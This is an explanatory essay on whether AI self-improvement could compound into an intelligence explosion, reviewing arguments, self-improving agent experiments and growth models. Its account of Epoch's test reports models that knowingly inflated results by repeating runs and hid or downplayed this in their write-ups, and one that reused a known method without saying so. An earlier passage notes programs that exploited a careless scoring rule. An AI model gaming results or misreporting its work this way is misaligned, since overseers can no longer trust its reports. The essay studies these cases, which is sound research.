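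Hall asks whether minds above some level of ability, which the paper calls universality, can improve themselves indefinitely. Chimpanzees are clearly below that level, since they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Individual people may be below it too, because they forget, die, and get stuck in their assumptions. But science as a whole replaces its members and its assumptions, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them that works as science does. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but needs many AIs at the level of research scientists, whereas a machine of average human ability, running very fast, might simply get a lot of work done.

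Hall expected this requirement to slow any takeoff, partly because the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast was wrong, since AI systems already write code for new AI systems, though the logical point still holds. But Hall concludes too much from the argument from science, because learning without an upper bound could be as slow as the series that needs 600 generations to double.

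Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect at least the first few gains. He considers a machine that equals von Neumann at computer science but thinks faster, runs in many copies, and explores the subject more deeply than all earlier AI designers. If this machine could not build anything better than itself, people could not build anything better than it either. Anyone who expects human engineers to keep improving AI beyond that level should expect the machine to be able to do so too. How long its successors could keep building better ones is a separate question.

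### What computer chess shows

Many processes besides AI research turn effort into progress, and their progress has followed very different curves. Yudkowsky's examples include chess programs (which sceptics often cite), chip manufacture, the world economy and scientific publishing. He warns that people tend to choose whichever precedent suits their view.

A post published by Princeton CITP includes a graph of the strength of the best chess programs from the 1980s to 2018. Computing power grew exponentially over this period, and the performance of the algorithms grew similarly, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. The writer, a specialist in the resources that computations require, asks what would happen if exponentially more intelligence likewise brought only steady gains in the ability to design machines. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its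 own logarithm. After time T it would reach roughly T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The writer finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says that we can't know for sure.

The conclusion depends on how we measure skill, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player who leads by 100 points can expect to win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.78 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78.

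Suppose that every doubling of a machine's intelligence adds 100 points to its rating as a designer. If the speed of progress is proportional to the rating, we get the slow growth that the post describes. If it is proportional to the odds instead, every doubling of intelligence makes progress 1.78 times as fast, and intelligence grows roughly as the sixth power of time. If each doubling added 120 points, the odds would double too, and growth would be exponential. With more than 120 points, it would be faster than exponential. A straight line on a graph of ratings is compatible with all of these outcomes.

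We need to know how much faster AI research goes when a better machine does it, and neither rating points nor odds measure that. We can't learn it from chess, because chess programs don't design their successors. People designed them, and did it well. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. That difference is worth odds of about 18 to 1, and it came from better design rather than more hardware.

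Princeton CITP also argues that, whichever scale is used, exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially too. Computing power grew roughly ten-billionfold over several decades, but this changed people's lives only gradually because we do not value it for its own sake.

### Can one machine outrun a civilisation?

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* makes a broader case against the argument. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, so an engineer cannot increase it by improving the brain alone. He compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not by itself make the factory produce more. He also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve the great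 outstanding problems by themselves. No individual could build a human-level AI either, because that takes a civilisation working over generations with books, computers and institutions. Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI would be no more able than a single human to create something greater than itself.

Chollet also points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots can make even better ones, and money earns more money. In his view, such systems do not explode because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. His main example is science, where researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields as knowledge grows. He says medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades, and physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

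Yudkowsky replied point by point in an article that MIRI published the same year. He agrees that a mind needs experience of its environment, but says this does not mean it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games to study, and after three days of playing against itself it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. He also applies Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its body and surroundings too, and the cleverest chimpanzees achieve little more than the others. If these facts limited intelligence in general, people could not be much more capable than chimpanzees. Humans all have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can infer little from the range of human ability about a machine with a brain a hundred times larger.

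These replies are effective against the claim that no single system can greatly exceed human ability, but they give less support to self-amplification. AlphaGo Zero became much better at Go but no better at designing programs that learn Go. Its programmers had given it its learning method. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that the progress in Go involved nothing he would call a seed AI. Go is also unusually convenient because a computer can play millions of games quickly and can always determine who won, whereas an experiment in AI design may take weeks on expensive hardware.

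Chollet says that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has. People have found ways around one shortage after another, which is why growth did not end when medieval farmers ran short of wheat. The economy's growth refutes Chollet's general rule, but it does not support Yudkowsky's forecast of an explosion, because growth of a few per cent a year corresponds to a k only slightly above 1.

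The two agree that science has recently progressed at a roughly steady rate but disagree about why. Yudkowsky blames human institutions and human brains, which have to learn everything from scratch in each generation, whereas an AI could copy all its knowledge to another AI. Machines would escape much of the slowdown if he is right, but not if the problems themselves have become harder.

### Harder problems and slower steps

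Thorstad argues that research problems have become harder. Research is like fishing in a deep pond, where the fish in shallow water are caught first and those that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad accepts that an AI would cope better than people with the growing mass of knowledge. But it would still face increasingly hard problems, and over many cycles of self-improvement even a slight increase in difficulty adds up.

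The history of chips both supports this objection and shows its limit. Over 43 years, the research required for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but a doubling every two years would have made chips about three million times as powerful. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if the researchers had run on those chips and sped up with them. Their capacity for work would have grown far more than eighteenfold, and progress would have accelerated. AI researchers, unlike human engineers, do run on chips. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. These arguments require the ability to do research to grow faster than the difficulty, which is the threshold described in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

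Faster thinking will not be enough if something else holds up the work. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some bottlenecks of this kind to remain, especially where progress depends on mining materials, building factories or generating power. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He still allows for bottlenecks in his answer to Chollet, where he guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, which would still fit half a century of research into a year. By Thorstad's arithmetic, that guess implies that about 2 per cent of the work cannot go any faster.

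Physical limits apply to every version of the argument. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much energy runs through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Yudkowsky answers that a limit may be too far away to help us, just as a supernova's heat is finite but nobody could survive it. He also expects an AI to improve its software first, on hardware it already has or can rent. Thorstad doubts how much room is left there, since people have been refining search methods and neural networks for decades, though nobody knows how close these methods are to the best possible software.

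Thorstad's last objection about growth is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. The gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo points, so the problem of scale applies again. That problem is less obvious for the other three fields, which makes them better evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent faster-than-linear rise in benchmark scores, which is evidence against Thorstad's objection, although the problem of scale applies to benchmarks too.

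Both Thorstad and Princeton CITP put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. An explosion would require growth to last, and fast growth often ends early. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population kept growing faster and became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

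Yudkowsky thinks sceptics also have a burden of proof, because anyone who forecasts that AI will grow at the pace of the world economy, or stall near the human level, is also making claims about returns. He believes those claims would be harder to defend in the same detail. How much either side has to prove depends on how much growth it predicts. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what we know, so the objection is much weaker against a few rounds of self-improvement than against a hundred.

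## What has happened when AI systems were set to improve AI systems?

Since 2023, researchers have tested small versions of the self-improvement loop, mostly on AI agents. An agent consists of a language model, which generates text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that sets the model's prompts, gives it tools such as a file editor, and acts on its answers. Rewriting a scaffold costs much less than training a new language model, so the experimenters let agents rewrite their scaffolds but kept the language model the same.

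A score can rise without self-amplification. If a designer makes eighty attempts at a better agent and keeps the best one, that agent will probably beat the original even if the designer has not improved. A better test compares the self-improving run with a control run in which the original agent designs every new version. If the self-improving run does better, the improved agents are probably better designers too.

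### The same loop helped one model and hurt two others

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind around a short program called an improver. The improver takes code and a rule for scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. The improver is also code, so they could run it on itself.

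An improver's score was how well it improved programs for another task. The task was a puzzle in which each string of ten 0s and 1s has a label. The label depends on whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and a few of the labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings. The language model did not see the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it could not tailor the improver to the puzzle directly.

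The average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, then a leading model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 started ahead, at 65 per cent against GPT-4's 61, but only 12 per cent of its runs improved the score by at least 3 per cent. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies was to replace random pieces of text in a program, which does little damage to a short solution but can ruin a longer improver, and the damaged improver then had to carry out the next round. This suggests that the loop makes a system worse below some threshold of ability, though three models are too few to locate that threshold.

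GPT-4's gains carried over to other puzzles. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from the fourth round on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on assigning facilities to locations.

They warn that an improver that is better at improving other programs need not be better at improving itself, which is one reason the score sometimes fell from one round to the next. This is a small example of the difference between G and G′. They also did not believe that their scaffolds were better than those experts had written by hand, so the experiment did not reach the base case even for scaffolds. The loop could also produce programs that scored well only because the scoring rule was careless. In an early version, some programs returned their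 answers in an unexpected format and were scored as over 1,000 per cent accurate.

### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe, is a larger loop. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests it. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

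1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent examines the records of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well.
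5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent. The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the changes in every iteration. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs in existing Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

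The agents found practical improvements. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, for instance, while later versions could view particular lines and replace pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

In the control run, where the original agent made all the changes, scores improved at first but soon levelled off. The self-improving run ended higher on both benchmarks. This is direct evidence for small-scale self-amplification, because agents that were better at coding were also better at producing good agents. It doesn't show that the gains stay in proportion, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

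In another run, without the archive, the newest working version always modified itself to produce the next one. This run came closest to the popular picture of a single line of ever-better machines. It did worse than the full system because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

Even in the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Taken literally, the inductive step failed both times. The process continued because the system kept many agents and could build on ones that scored lower than their parents. So the experiment supports a weaker claim than the usual one: a search through many successors can find a better one, even though a better designer doesn't reliably build one.

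To find out how general the improvements were, Zhang and colleagues put different language models into the finished scaffold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original scaffold scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. They also tested each winning agent on the benchmark that had not been used to develop it. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points over the starting level, while the agent from the SWE-bench run had gained 30. So even between two programming benchmarks, an improvement may carry over almost completely or hardly at all.

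As for the base case, the best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, though it was still behind the best closed-source agents. An AI had therefore come close to human experts at designing a scaffold for a given model, but its success depended on a language model that people had designed, a selection rule that people had written, and benchmarks that scored every attempt.

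### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. But Wang, Piekos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants become.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the pooled performance of its clade, the branch of the family tree that begins with it. Suppose agent A solves 40 per cent of the tasks but its descendants solve about 35 per cent, while agent B solves only 30 per cent but its descendants solve about 45. A system that selects parents by their own scores will favour A, although B is the better ancestor. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, calls the clade measure clade-level meta-productivity and reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions,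 a system that knew its true value for each agent could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. No real system knows the true values in advance, because they depend on descendants that do not exist yet.

If a coding score measures design ability, cases like A and B are evidence against strict tracking, because more G comes with less capacity to create systems with G. A defender of the step could plausibly reply that the score is a poor measure of design ability. But that would also weaken the evidence for the step, since researchers usually rely on such scores to infer that AI is becoming a better designer.

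### When the task is not programming

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why coding is a favourable case for self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on coding, and they also modify themselves by coding, so the skill being tested is the one they use to improve themselves. In other domains, the two skills generally differ. An agent tested on writing poetry, for example, could get better at poetry without getting any better at editing its own program.

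The Darwin Gödel Machine also contains a procedure that its agents cannot change. People wrote it for coding tasks, and it uses an agent's past results to generate the instruction for the next modification. This procedure determines what the agents work on, however good they become.

The remedy is to let the agents change that part too. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can therefore change how it makes improvements. At the start, the task agent makes only one call to a language model. The meta agent has a file editor and a tool for running commands, and is given the locations of the code and the earlier results. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive from the earlier system. They held the language models, tasks and scoring fixed, and in the main experiments they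 also fixed the rule for selecting parents.

They first checked that the more general system could still improve at coding. Its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent over 80 iterations, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

They then ran 100 iterations in which the system had to improve at two quite different tasks at once. In *paper review*, an agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In *robot reward design*, an agent reads a description of what a simulated four-legged robot should do and writes a reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour during training. Agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, but were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs. In paper review, a score of 1 would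 mean that every prediction was right.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
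| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The coding version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did not improve, as its builders expected. Hyperagents improved at both tasks and did significantly better than the control that kept the original meta agent, so part of the gain came from getting better at designing. A single line of successors, with no archive, again did badly. On the robot test, the full system's rewards nearly always made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often only made it stand tall.

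However, the score of 0.710 for paper review exaggerates the gain. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Notes that the agent saved during one run imply that conferences had accepted about half of its practice papers. If the test papers were similar, an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system is also not statistically significant. Hyperagents usefully automated work that human engineers would otherwise have had to do, but there is no clear evidence that they did it better.

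The changes to the meta agent were sensible. Some added a program to record each generation's scores and show whether they were rising. Others added a memory for lessons and plans. According to one set of notes, generation 55 predicted 63 per cent of decisions correctly but rejected too many papers, and a later correction overshot, with generation 66 accepting 94 per cent. A proposal for a rule somewhere in between follows in the notes.

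### Did the improved improver work somewhere new?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a meta agent that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots could produce agents for a third task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They let the meta agent create up to 50 new agents but did not let it change itself. They scored it by taking the best new agent's test score minus that of the agent it started with.

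The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. So did the designers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, even though their earlier agents had become good at reviewing papers. The meta agents from the hyperagent runs had a median gain of 0.630.

When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the improved meta agent (the designer) and started from the original task agent, the gain was 0.620. When they transferred only the improved task agent, the gain was 0.100. The benefit therefore came mostly from the better designer rather than from what its earlier task agents had learned.

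This is a small working example of H′, Chalmers's term for the capacity to create systems with some other ability. The transferred agents scored 0.0 at grading mathematics, yet they could produce agents that graded it fairly well. This gives some practical support to Chalmers's suggestion that design ability might bring other abilities through offshoots. But here, too, the original task agent scored zero because of the format of its answers, and the frozen language model supplied whatever mathematical knowledge the graders had. The improved designer was better at getting that knowledge out of the model, whose own mathematical ability did not change.

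Finally, they let self-improvement continue on the grading task for 200 iterations. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred improvements mainly gave the system a faster start. The final results could be similar because both sets of runs were approaching the limit of what the frozen model could do, or because the improved method had little more to offer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. When the system started from a strong human-written grader, it raised that grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

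Zhang and colleagues see evidence that improvements can accumulate from one run to another, but say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The important result for the inductive step is that improvement in designing can carry over to an unfamiliar task. The experiment gives much less support to the claim that each improvement leads to another of proportionate size.

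### Can an AI invent a better training method?

All these loops edited scaffolds, but the intelligence-explosion argument requires machines that can also improve the models inside them. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI can do part of that work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gives an AI agent the starting point of a recent research project and checks whether it can find an improvement as good as the one human researchers found.

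The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When developers train a model to write code, they usually tell it only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses the accompanying text, such as an error message that explains why a program crashed, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

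Epoch chose two models that had not seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI training, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. The baseline was a strong existing training method, and Epoch expressed each result as a share of SDPO's gain over that baseline.

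On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure dropped to 15 per cent. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods rather than a new idea. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. This matters for a self-improvement loop as well as for honesty, because a designer that mistakes luck for progress, or reports it as progress, passes on a useless change to the next generation unless somebody checks.

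Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out while Epoch was preparing its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so testing them could show only whether they could make the method work, not whether they would have invented it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

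These results are evidence against the claim that the tested models had already met the base case for inventing training methods. They are weaker evidence about how far AI is from meeting it. Epoch based the test on a single human innovation, which it chose after the innovation had succeeded. Most human experts given the same starting point and computing time would probably not have discovered SDPO either, so an AI could fail this test and still be as good as a typical researcher. The difficulty of discovering SDPO is a weaker explanation for the two models' failure to produce even a modest new improvement.

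### Good engineers, poor judges

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published them. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question, and members of the original teams then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

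The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate funds for experiments. It handled all the engineering. It rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem it could not solve was a bug in its scaffold, which the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that it would get stuck on errors.

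The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections. The graders thought the agent's initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But it tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. In the tables project, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work, an inference one grader called "a huge leap".

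More thinking time or money would probably not have helped much, since both runs left over half of their budget for model calls unspent. Criticism did not help either. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers, but these reviewers judged only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

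To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. After some trial runs, they had also asked Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold, which amounts to one round of AI improving AI. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

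The study covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and report that the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch's test.

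Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The base case therefore holds for only some parts of AI design. If this continued, self-improvement would be fast where a computer can score the result and slow where someone has to judge which question is worth pursuing or when to abandon an idea. This may be a case of what Chalmers calls joint self-amplification, where self-improvement stalls unless judgement improves along with engineering.

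It is unclear whether the loop needs that kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of frontier AI development may consist of improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. Their results also describe models from mid-2026, and the field is changing fast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

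## Do the gains compound, and how fast?

A hundredfold gain in design ability over 49 generations could take four years or fifty. To estimate how fast AI would improve, we need a model of how its rate of improvement depends on its current ability.

### The basic growth equation

Let A be some measure of AI's ability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for growth that feeds on itself:

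dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace (it is not Yudkowsky's k), and r determines how much faster a better AI improves.

- If r is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one, and A rises in a straight line.
- If r is between 0 and 1, a better AI improves faster, but doubling A less than doubles the speed. Growth is slower than exponential.
- If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. Growth is exponential, like money earning compound interest.
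- If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Growth is faster than exponential, and A reaches infinity at a definite date.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) |
|---|---|---|
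| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 years |

With an r of 1.5, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the six weeks after the tenth doubling. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Researchers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, perhaps because of a physical limit, but it could still describe a very large rise in ability up to that point.

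AI keeps improving in every row of the table, including the one where a thousandfold increase takes a thousand years. Chalmers's proof requires proportional gains, such as a steady 10 per cent per generation. If every generation takes equally long, such gains produce exponential growth, so his condition corresponds to an r of at least 1.

### When AI supplies the researchers

To find r, we need to know what makes research go faster. Many recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

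dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. Its exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. It is greater than 0, so the exponent on A is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays the same. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

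AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of research that it does with each unit of computing power. The total amount of labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A is now above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 0.6 and progress gradually falls behind an exponential. With AI researchers, it is 1.2 and progress explodes even with no new chips. If we swap the two values, the exponent with AI researchers is only 0.8, so there is no explosion. The equation therefore allows an explosion even though ideas get harder to find, as long as each improvement adds enough researchers to make up for the extra difficulty.

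Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the same condition as a single number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their returns parameter is how many times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β, so a value above 1 means a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in computing hardware or the number of human researchers. They estimate that the parameter is between 1 and 4.

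In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares this range with estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
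| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the highest is for language models, which matter most here. But three of the four ranges extend below 1, and a small error near 1 changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

### More researchers or better ones?

In this model, A is efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each as clever as before. Ord points out that this is a *labour explosion*, not an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. But an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

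Jones's equation also lets more researchers substitute for better ones. Tadepalli notes that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because if research sometimes requires an idea that no student would have, adding more students may not help.

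For the inductive step, a returns parameter above 1 therefore supports the claim that each generation can field a larger workforce, which is weaker than the claim that each generation is a better designer than the last. The workforce as a whole may well be a better designer, as Chalmers argues when he relies on speed and numbers instead of the proportionality thesis. But the model gives no reason to expect a larger workforce to have an ability that its members lack, such as the ability to negotiate.

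### How long does a generation take?

The basic equation makes it look as if growth faster than exponential must reach infinity. Ord shows that this depends on the equation's form. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Then:

dA/dt = k × A × log A

This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite on every date. Such growth is rare in smooth equations like these, but it becomes the normal result once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

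A laboratory cannot use a model to design the next one until it has finished the model. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. If no generation can take less than a month, a year contains at most twelve, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions both hold:

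1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements, added together, have no limit.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A could rise by only a fixed amount each generation and still reach infinity in finite time, provided the generations shortened quickly enough.

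Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but improving the initial training of a language model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably run out if the slower ones stopped. This fits the experiments in which agents rewrote their scaffolds around a frozen language model.

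If each generation brings a 10 per cent gain, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, so the time needed depends heavily on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first generation takes six months.

- If every generation takes six months, the hundredfold gain takes 24 and a half years.
- If each generation takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it takes five years, but the last generation has to be finished in little more than a day.
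- If the generations shorten in the same way but can never take less than a month, it takes just under seven years.

If there is a minimum time between AI generations, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI's capabilities level off. This ceiling could be far below the best possible intelligence, for instance because neural networks have limits or because the training data contain too little about some skills.

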